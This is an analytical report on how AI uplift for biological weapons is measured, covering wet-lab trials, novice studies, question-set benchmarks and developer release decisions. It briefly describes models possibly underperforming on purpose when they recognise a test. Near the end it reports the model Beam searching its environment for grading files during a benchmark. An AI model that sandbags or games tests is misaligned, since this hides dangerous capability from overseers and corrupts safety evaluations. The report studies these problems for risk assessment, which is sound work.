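| She recognises a good reply | She believes the warning about bacteria, not a suggestion to add sugar | Trials with people |
| She has the hand skill | She transfers the yeast without letting bacteria in | Wet-lab trials |
| She has materials and time | She has clean flasks and another week | Hardly anything, since trials usually supply both |

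Question sets don't test the third link because the question writer has already supplied the clue that a beginner might leave out, as in the PCR question about the unmixed tube. UK AISI's questions written in a novice's voice are a partial exception. A multi-select question tests whether the model can tell good advice from bad, but not whether the user can.

Invented figures show how the six links combine. If they hold 90%, 95%, 50%, 70%, 40% and 80% of the time, independently of one another, all six hold about 10% of the time. Halving the model's knowledge would lower that to 5%, while perfect knowledge would raise it only to 11%. Better questions from the beginner would help more: if the third link held 75% of the time, the total would be 14%. A rising score therefore matters most while models are weak. The links aren't independent, though, because a better model might ask the beginner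 for useful details, such as what her broth smells like.

Hand skill and materials limit novices with or without a model. If clumsy transfers ruin half of all cultures, success rates of 20% without a model and 40% with one fall to 10% and 20%. The model still doubles a novice's chance of success, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, so a trial needs more people to detect it.

### The Active Site trial

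*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the trial's main report. Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so not all were new to the subject.

The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using models. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not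 know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus cannot replicate naturally and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

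Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the observed rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

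### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

A standard approximation gives the number of people that each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without models and *p*₂ is the rate with them. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ at 6.6% and *p*₂ at 22%, the numerator is about 1.83 and the denominator 0.0237, so *n* is about 77. The trial's groups were that size, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models more than tripled the success rate.

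The same formula gives the group sizes for other effects.

| Success without models | Success with models | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% | 1.42 | About 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 22% | 3.3 | About 77 |
| 50% | 71% | 1.42 | About 81 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and would need a rise to about 20% by the same approximation. Their own calculation after the trial gave similar results, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17.5%).

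The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the novices found cloning and virus production much harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. The trial would still almost certainly have detected a fivefold effect, but it would have missed a doubling more often than not.

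### One task at a time

Active Site reports higher success rates for single tasks than for the full sequence, so single tasks offer a better chance of detecting a moderate effect.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The largest gap was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without, and chance would produce a gap that large in the models' favour 2.5% of the time. This is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks after the pipetting one, and four independent tests would produce at least one result below 5% by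 chance about 19% of the time. The people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and with fewer attempts.

The advantage of having a model is clearer in partial progress. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must finish the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries over. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps estimates an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people advance, depending on the task.

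Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that using a model would multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could finish a task unaided, 28% would finish it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, so it is more useful as a reason to run another trial than as a firm result. It is still the best single estimate available of how much models help novices in the laboratory, and it is far smaller than the gap between models and experts on the VCT might suggest.

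Models appeared to help with two of the three core tasks but not with the whole sequence. The percentages for virus production correspond to 14 people with models and nine without. Only four of the 14 also finished the cloning task, compared with five of the nine. These people had completed all three tasks, because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. If success at virus production and success at cloning had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet-only group would have completed the sequence (18% of 12%), not 6.6%. The successes evidently clustered in a few able people, and the main result depended a good deal on which group those people happened to be in.

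### When the advice was wrong

The cloning task shows most clearly where the link between higher scores and laboratory progress failed. Before starting the lab work, the novices had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, even though this desk work should have suited them. Novices with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones about as often.

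Of the 77 novices with models, 60 requested materials and 56 of those requests counted as correct, but only 12 people finished the task, so poor manual skill at first seemed to be the bigger problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that used the novices' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method.

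That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench even with a correct plan. The people who chose a workable plan were probably more able to begin with, so 41% is likely to be too high an estimate of how many of the rest would have succeeded with one.

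Even so, the figure shows how much a better model might add. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That would be 32% of the group, twice the actual rate, without any change in manual skill.

The models' mistakes explain why models didn't help with cloning, but they don't explain why the task was hard, because the internet-only group used no model and did no better. Novices struggled to read the sequences correctly with or without the models of 2025.

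According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and older models were much worse at handling poorly written requests. SecureBio built the VCT and has an interest in showing that a disappointing trial does not discredit such tests. But Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, has noticed the same improvement. He told The Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

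How the novices used the models may also have limited their results. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could show a model what a beginner fails to mention. Yet heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, and neither did people who uploaded more images. People whose cells are dying have more reason to ask for help, so this doesn't prove that more use doesn't help.

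Between the second and eighth weeks, the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models helped. In the same article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of cold war bioweapons programmes, says the underlying difficulty is that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

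People with more training should be better at spotting bad advice, so a trial with novices may provide little evidence about them. Anthropic found that PhD-level experts who used its models wrote protocols for complex virology experiments faster and better than experts with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times, all of those protocols still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail.

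### Novices take the exam

In a study led by Scale AI, Zhang and colleagues gave the written tests to novices. This tests whether people can get good answers from models and recognise them, but involves no bench work. Novices with models scored 27.7% on VCT questions, compared with 5.1% for novices without them. Experts had scored 22.2%, though they spent much less time on each question.

The gap is large, but it comes from a small number of participants. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written question sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, did the longer computer-based tasks. Some participants in both groups had previously tested language models, so they may have been better than most novices at questioning them.

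In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' adjusted scores across all eight benchmarks rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two percentages.

The novices scored 28% on the VCT using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its own, o3 scored 43.8%, so copying its answers would have raised the novices' score from about 5% to 44%. They achieved nearly 60% of that gain. Hindustan Times compares the 28% with scores of 55% to 61% for models working alone, which makes it look as though the novices missed half of what the models knew, but those scores belong to newer models than the ones the novices used.

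Other question sets gave different results. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model alone (41.1%). On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, they scored 25.3%, well below the best model's 49.2% and the experts' 32.5%. They outscored every model on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had found its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

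Models gave no advantage on a long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the paper removed the need to search the literature. If they are right, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may come from helping people find information, which matters less to anyone who already knows what to read.

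Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense on tests where the model alone would have done better than the person. On the Active Site cloning task, deferring to the model could have led people to the wrong DNA.

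Both studies came out in February 2026 and used models from much the same period. In one, novices with models scored more than five times as high on VCT questions as those without. In the other, novices with models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory sequence. Because the people and tasks differed, comparing the two results can't show how much uplift is lost between a written test and laboratory work. Still, the contrast is a strong reason not to treat uplift on a written test as uplift in a laboratory.

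### Hands, buildings and repeated failure

Doubts about these tests predate the trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found it to be at an early stage and often speculative. Sceptics of the risk mostly point to three physical obstacles, and the trial provides more evidence about some of these than others.

Hand skill may be one factor in how far a novice gets. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory work from hands-on mentors, not from reading, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses. The low success rates for cloning and virus production seem to support her, although the notebooks show that many cloning failures began with a bad plan.

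The cell culture result counts against the strongest version of this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. Yet 55% of the novices managed it with no mentor and no model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so they probably learned some things from video that text could not teach. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, goes further, arguing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the tacit knowledge barrier is coming to an end, but the trial supports him on only one of its three tasks.

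Another obstacle is infrastructure. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed, but respond that many people already have access to one and that an attacker might not need one. The trial can't settle this, because Active Site provided the building, equipment and materials. Its success rates are therefore higher than they would be for novices starting from nothing. It is less clear whether a model would also help those novices less, since it might help them find equipment too.

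The remaining obstacle is the need to test, fail and try again. According to a University of Cambridge analysis, AI could probably help with design, but nobody can avoid repeated testing in the real world. The analysis calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". This fits the trial, where people with models started tasks more often but rarely finished the hardest ones. A model could still speed up the process by reducing the number of failures. There was some sign of this in cell culture, where the novices with models needed fewer attempts.

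Those who take the risk more seriously reply that the trial understates how much models can help an attacker. Their best argument is that the trial used older models, which made mistakes that newer ones no longer make. They also point out, as Ho and Berg did before the results appeared, that such studies are shorter than a real attempt would be. An attacker might spend a year on the work, whereas participants had 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

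Motivation is harder to assess. Ho and Berg suggest that a real attacker would be more determined than a study participant. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They were evidently not idle, but regular attendance at paid work doesn't show that they were as driven as someone with an obsession.

Other features of the trial made it easier than a real project. The novices worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them. The cloning task was simpler than real ones, and the virus was an easy one to make. Luca Righetti, another senior author, says in Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. Nine of the 153 completed the core sequence in eight weeks, but five of those nine had no AI model, so their success is evidence about how hard the work is rather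 than what AI adds to it.

### From uplift to risk

Even a reliable measure of uplift would not be an estimate of risk, because risk also depends on motive, and few people want to carry out an attack. Transformer notes that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. People who answer forecasting surveys have to weigh ability and motive together.

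In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models were assumed to have gained several new capabilities.

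One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the VCT. The experts' fivefold increase in risk, to 1.5%, assumes the other capabilities as well. They may also have seen the test score as a sign of general progress in AI, rather than thinking that answering such questions makes an epidemic more likely. If the best models now match such a team, as Hindustan Times reports, that meets one of the conditions but doesn't by itself make 1.5% the experts' current estimate.

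The same institute also surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before they knew its results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare those results with the predictions of three groups, including superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median prediction for the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and models |
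|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the result in both columns. This may be because experts often struggle to remember what it was like to be a beginner. With only 17 virologists, their median is uncertain, but their error is a reason for caution about question sets that rely on specialists to judge what would help a novice.

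The result changed people's estimates of the risk only slightly. Of the 65 who took a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. That is a little over twice the 0.3% they gave when they assumed a 5% success rate with models.

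One panel raised its estimate to 0.7% when it imagined a fivefold gain in the laboratory, and the other raised its estimate to 1.5% when it imagined a list of capabilities that included a test score. The comparison is rough because the panels and their definitions of the disaster differed. The full list may have described a much more capable model than a fivefold gain implies. People may also have found a list of impressive abilities more alarming than a success rate of 25%.

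### Waiting for newer models

By early November 2026, no comparable wet-lab trial with models from that year had appeared. Reflection AI's trial of its model Beam had only 20 novices. Active Site is running a follow-up, and Hindustan Times reported in May that the results should come out later in 2026.

Developers continue to build tests that involve only models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. It uses raw experimental data because the tidy charts in scientific papers can hide the ambiguity of real results. The benchmark tests whether a model can interpret messy evidence, which question sets have mostly not tested, but no novice takes part.

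Righetti explains in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that trials lag behind model releases because they take so long. The Active Site study took four people more than a year to set up, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run for each release. An error found months after a release is tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

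A laboratory trial can cost less than a question set. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. According to METR's post, most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little to the total. However, each new trial needs new novices, whereas a question set can be reused.

A repeat of the trial would also need more people or easier tasks. Respondents to Parry and colleagues' second survey predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. With about 77 people per group and an unchanged success rate without models, neither result would be statistically significant. Even if the newer models doubled the novices' success rate, a trial of that size would probably not detect the increase.

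## How do developers turn scores into release decisions?

Developers can't wait a year for a laboratory trial before deciding whether to release a finished model, so they rely on question-set scores, a few other tests, and a policy that requires stronger safeguards above certain capability thresholds. No score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so developers also have to decide what to do when the scores are inconclusive. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could no longer rule out the danger. In 2026, Reflection AI released a model because it judged that the model added little to what people could already download.

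### What a pass leaves open

A model that could give a novice serious help with a weapon would almost certainly know the underlying science, so it should pass a test of that science. Many models that couldn't give such help will pass too. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 30% before testing, and that dangerous models pass 98% of the time and harmless ones 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 41%.

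The test becomes less useful as harmless models get better at it. If 95% of them pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 31%, so the developer can neither rule out the danger nor show that it exists.

A test can stop providing evidence of safety long before models saturate it, because a model only has to exceed the score below which the developer would have considered it safe. That threshold is often the expert baseline. On the VCT, for example, o3 answered fewer than half of the questions correctly but still far outscored the virologists, so OpenAI could hardly have cited the result as evidence that the model knew little about virology.

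Developers should take these scores from a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions, because refusals lower the score without removing the knowledge, which is still available to anyone who gets past them.

A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. This is the worst error for a rule-out test because it makes a dangerous model look safe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model is much more aware of being tested than earlier ones, although the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed.

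### How the question sets ran out

By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered top scores on most of the public biology sets close to the maximum, with the VCT as the main exception. The table gives top scores from before and after their comparison.

| Date | Question set | Model | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | WMDP-Bio | GPT-4 | 81.6% | No comparison here |
| April 2025 | VCT | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
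| April 2026 | VCT | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| July 2026 | Gryphon set | GPT-5.6, refusals counted as correct | 84.1% | 80% |
| November 2026 | VCT, text-only part of a revised version | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| November 2026 | World Class Biology | Kimi K3 | 47.9% | Below 14% |

The last two rows come from Reflection AI, which compared only open-weight models. Its VCT scores cover the 107 text-only questions in a revised set of 279, so they don't show whether GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5.

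The VCT is still useful for telling strong models apart, but it has never been able to rule out expert-level knowledge in the strongest ones, because o3 had already outscored the virologists in the month the test came out. Newer sets have the same problem. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert score of 31%, the weakest by 17 points.

A developer could choose a higher threshold, such as the score of a team of experts. The developer would then have to argue that a model that outscores every individual expert but not the team is safe, and the test can't show whether it is.

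The developers in the next table combined question sets with other kinds of test.

| Model | Question sets | Other biology tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | VCT, part of LAB-Bench, bioweapons knowledge questions | Planning trial, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, computer-based tasks | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June 2026) | Short-answer ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, Gryphon set, virology questions | Two computer-based design tests | High, below Critical |
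| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | "Additional static evaluations" | Assessments against two kinds of threshold, external testing | Release in stages |
| Beam (November 2026) | Four biology sets; WMDP-Chem | Two computer-based tasks, refusal test, planning trial | Limited |

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could provide this level of help, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not met even Anthropic's most conservative biological thresholds.

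No single score determined Anthropic's decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ten evaluations for the model, including red-teaming by the consultancy Deloitte. Anthropic set thresholds for some of them, such as the fivefold improvement in its planning trial. But it said it was unsure how a gain in such a trial translated into real uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The company made the final judgement itself, citing continued improvement in the model's knowledge and concluding that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

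Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in adding extra safeguards when it released its model, even though they found no strong evidence in existing tests that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. These views are consistent only if the developer has to show that its model is safe. If critics had to show that it was dangerous, the same results would have supported a release without the extra safeguards.

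The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, while unnecessary ones frustrate some legitimate biologists and can be relaxed later. The drawback is that once the available tests are too easy for strong models, developers will be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in almost any of them. Scores will then no longer affect whether a new model gets the safeguards, and the only open question will be whether it reaches the next threshold.

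Anthropic has since moved away from a simple pass or fail. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the version of its policy adopted in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of part of that model's system card, the new policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how that changes the previous report.

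Anthropic's policy has a lower threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with novel weapons. In June 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

Question sets are little help in determining whether a model has reached the higher threshold. Each question needs an answer that specialists already agree on, so a set can test whether a model knows what experts know, but not whether it could invent something new. A model that failed the questions would probably be bad at inventing things too, but strong models no longer fail them.

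Developers can also simplify the decision by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new one. The comparison also depends on what "overall" covers, since a model could be weaker in general but stronger in virology.

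Anthropic can also restrict what a released model will do, rather than withhold the model entirely. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as forms of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5: a higher rating and fewer refusals

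In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in biology and chemistry means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical rating means it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself with suitable equipment. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High but below Critical.

The High rating was no surprise, because OpenAI had trained the model from GPT-5.5, which already had that rating, and then added biology data.

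The model scored 36.4% on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, well below the experts' 54%, but this did not change its rating. A low score is reassuring only if an attacker would need the skill being tested, and it is doubtful that an attacker would need to spot planted errors like those in ProtocolQA.

The system card sets an explicit level of concern for only two of its tests, and neither is a question set. In one, the model must predict which of five designed proteins will work, and OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level of concern. It reasons that experiments are costly and errors build up from step to step, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. For example, if the other steps together succeed half the time, raising the remaining step's success rate from 10% to 50% raises the project's chance of success from 5% to 25%.

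This reasoning is sensible, but it holds only if people can't make many attempts. A step with a 21% chance of success has about a 50% chance of working at least once in three independent attempts. The right threshold therefore depends on how easily someone can try again and whether they can tell which attempt worked.

The other explicit threshold is for a DNA design test that compares the model with a free software tool. OpenAI would be concerned if the model won 80% of the comparisons, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won far fewer. The tool is the right baseline for measuring uplift because anyone can already use it. But the test covers only one narrow skill, so a poor result is weak evidence that the model falls short of Critical in general.

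OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for the release and found that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's safeguards for the model are unusual because they rely mainly on restricting who can use it. Organisations must show that they do legitimate research, have good oversight and can control access. OpenAI monitors their use and can withdraw access. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse clearly malicious ones, and did not set up automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model writes them. OpenAI therefore needs strong safeguards for a model rated High, but the rating does not determine which ones.

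### Gemini 4 Argon: two warning lines

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added an earlier threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not yet critical, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Reaching this threshold triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards.

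An earlier threshold makes sense when tests can't show exactly where the critical one is, because it lets a developer start adding safeguards while the evidence is still unclear. With only one threshold, the developer has to argue over the high-stakes question of whether its model is just above or just below it.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses CBRN risks against both lines. It gives about five pages to the critical level and about one to "additional static evaluations", which presumably include question sets. The heading and length suggest Google treats such tests as supporting evidence. That would be a change from mid-2025, when automatically marked questions made up around 80% of the company's biological evaluations.

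According to thezvi's reading of the safety assessment summary, Google can't rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. The summary covers several kinds of risk, so this remark alone doesn't show where Google places the model in biology or chemistry. The report is 217 pages, far longer than most, but thezvi complains of scores that gave him "no way to tell what they meant".

The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first limited the model to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking skills. It adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Biology doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the staged release, so a cautious release is not a sign that a model did well on biology questions.

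### Beam: compared with what?

Reflection AI instead assessed its open-weight model Beam by marginal risk, which is the change in risk when one more model becomes available, rather than how dangerous the model is in itself. Under its Open Safety Framework, a model is "Limited" if it doesn't materially help attackers more than defenders or add materially to the threats from comparable open-weight models.

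On this view, a high score is acceptable if other open models score as high. Beam came first on the human pathogen test and tied for third on the VCT. It came eighth of 13 on both World Class Biology and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, and eleventh on both computer-based tasks. Reflection AI concluded that Beam fell within the existing range in both biology and chemistry. It also considered an outside evaluation and obstacles unrelated to the model.

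A good argument for this approach is that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding Beam would protect nobody and deprive honest researchers of it. A rule based only on expert baselines would have blocked every model in the comparison.

But if each new model scores three points higher than the previous best, scores rise 30 points over ten releases even though no single release looks material. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a certain date, would keep developers from overlooking the total increase.

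The reasoning also depends on someone having tested the models already available. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no biological or chemical evaluation for DeepSeek's R1, while Anthropic had reported ten or more. Beam's comparison group includes later DeepSeek models. A developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it makes the next developer's model look less risky by comparison.

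#### Ten people per model

Reflection AI also ran a small planning trial. Twenty people with no scientific education and no schooling beyond undergraduate level had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against a rubric with 14 weighted parts, which the consultancy Nemesys Insights developed with outside specialists.

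Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection AI acknowledged this, yet concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because everyone in it had a model. Measuring uplift would have required a third group with only a search engine.

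The groups were also too small for the results to be reassuring. If none of ten people produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. The median score of zero describes the typical novice, but the risk comes from unusual people who get much further. The person who scored 56 may have been an exception, or one in ten similar people might do as well.

That person used Kimi K3, so the result counts in Beam's favour under marginal-risk reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the models already available are harmless. Reflection AI treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

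### Tests in which the model does the work

Because strong models pass so many question sets, developers have added tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps using software tools such as a programming environment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRYLAB-Bench* that question sets such as WMDP and the VCT show whether a model has hazardous knowledge but not whether it can apply it.

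ABC-Bench, the SecureBio benchmark in which every scored model beat the median expert, has three such tasks. Two involve designing DNA, and the third involves writing code for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that correspond to steps on the same route to harm, so a tester can estimate how far an agent would get. An agent that succeeded at the three steps 90%, 50% and 90% of the time, independently, would complete all three about 41% of the time. The real route has more steps than the benchmark covers, so the chance of completing it would be lower.

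The agents did best where they could follow published methods. Two models scored 100% on the robot task, while the experts averaged 20%. On the design task, which had no published method, the best model scored 78% and the others that attempted it scored 39% to 57%, while the experts scored 22%. Models sometimes only narrowly beat the median expert. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, ranked at the 54th percentile on the design task.

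Three models have no score on that task because they refused every attempt, so the results don't rule out that they could do it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100% on the other design task in the attempts it didn't refuse.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot code in a real laboratory, using a routine kit for joining harmless DNA. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini photographs of the robot and details of the materials, then passed on any error messages so the model could correct its code. All three experiments produced the expected DNA. This test goes further than any written answer because the robot handled the liquids, which takes care and which a novice might get wrong. Someone still had to own the robot, set it up and supply the materials.

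The experts' low scores partly result from the test's design. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally do the design tasks by hand or with a dedicated tool, not by writing code. They also expect that experts would score higher if they received feedback on early tasks before starting later ones. Letting experts work as they usually do would make the comparison fairer.

Tasks with tools can saturate too. In Reflection AI's version of the easier design task, three open-weight models passed every scored attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. On the harder task, Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% counting only its best attempt at each problem. The higher figure is more relevant only if the user can recognise a good attempt.

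Agents can also look for ways to game the test. During the easier task, Beam searched its environment for files that might contain the marking criteria or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but if such files had been there, a high score might have reflected only the model's ability to find them.
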